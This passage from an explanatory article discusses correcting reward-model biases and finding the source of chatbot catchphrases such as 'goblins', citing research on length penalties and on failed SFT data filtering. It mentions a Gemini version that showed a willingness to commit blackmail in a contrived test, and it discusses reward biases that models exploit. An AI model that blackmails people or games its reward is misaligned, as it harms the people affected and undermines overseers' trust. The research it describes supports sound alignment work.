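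A common way to correct a reward model is to measure how much its score depends on a feature across a fixed set of answers, then subtract that amount. The correction looks successful when checked on the same answers, because the corrected score no longer depends on the feature there. But a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model writes different answers, in which other features may have become more common, and the usual check wouldn't reveal this.

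Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has succeeded, shifted the problem to another feature or gone too far, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer. They propose training a chatbot with the corrected reward, or at least picking the chatbot's answers that score highest under it, and then checking several features of the resulting text. They recommend doing this with at least two starting models. For a catchphrase, those features should include the phrases most likely to replace it.

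In their length experiment, they deducted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The model became overconfident and less accurate on trivia, while its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed the same. They trained four models with different random seeds at each setting, so the deduction almost certainly caused these changes.

It is less certain that the reward model's bias toward confidence explains the change. Hedges add tokens, so the deduction could have discouraged them directly. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which would lower the reward by 0.36 points at the lighter setting. For the same reason, a developer who shortens a chatbot's answers might make some catchphrases rarer and others more common without changing how the reward treats wording.

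The researchers also examined two published corrections for length bias with five reward models, and found that tests on fixed answers had missed failures there too. Retraining reward models on edited pairs, as in the work on jargon and vagueness, needs the same follow-up, because a reward model that no longer favors jargon could still produce a chatbot with some other annoying habit.

### Removing a habit or removing its cause

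Developers can also suppress a phrase without changing the reward. When a banned phrase begins to appear in the chatbot's output, software can go back a few words and choose a different continuation. Developers can instead fine-tune the chatbot on answers without the phrase, as in the Italian experiment on corrective phrases.

Both methods work whatever caused the habit, so they can't be used to identify its source. Suppose two chatbots each use "aren't just" in 20% of their answers, one because of its example answers and the other because of a reward. Fine-tuning on plain answers might bring both down to 1%. Repeating their preference optimization without any reward for the phrase would leave the first chatbot near 20% and the second near the rate it had after SFT.

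The training has to restart from a checkpoint that the reward hasn't affected. If a developer only turns the reward off and continues training the finished chatbot, the habit may persist because nothing discourages it. That persistence wouldn't be evidence that the reward had played no part, as GPT-5.5's frequent mentions of creatures long after the first Nerdy answers show. The reward had also shaped some of the example answers, so a clean test would have to replace those too.

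Removing suspicious example answers from the training data doesn't always remove the unwanted trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had gone through SFT only. Two of them, confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario, came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts from training didn't.

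One possible reason is that the remaining answers from the old teacher still carried the trait, while the new teacher's answers taught something else. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which examples or features are responsible. If catchphrases behave the same way, deleting every example that mentions a goblin might not stop the model from mentioning goblins. That failure wouldn't show that the example answers had no role in causing the catchphrase. Rewriting the examples with another model is a stronger test, although it changes much more than one phrase.

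Even a clean removal experiment may not give a single figure for how much of a habit the reward caused. In the earlier example, SFT and preference optimization each multiply a phrase's odds by five, raising it from 1% of answers to about 20%. With either one removed, the phrase would reach only 4.8%, so each seems to account for 80% of the increase when the other is present. A developer would need four sets of runs, with and without each cause, to see how the two effects combine.

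Removing a whole reward can also affect more than the bias being tested. Without the Nerdy reward, ChatGPT might make fewer jokes of every kind, and the goblins could disappear too, even if the reward had never favored creatures in particular. A more precise experiment would keep the reward but change what it scores. Whenever an answer mentioned "root-rot goblins", the developer would replace this with "root rot" before calculating the score, then apply that score to the original answer. Mentioning goblins would then add nothing to the score, while other jokes would still count. If goblins became more common anyway, it would probably be because they tend to appear in answers that are playful in other ways.
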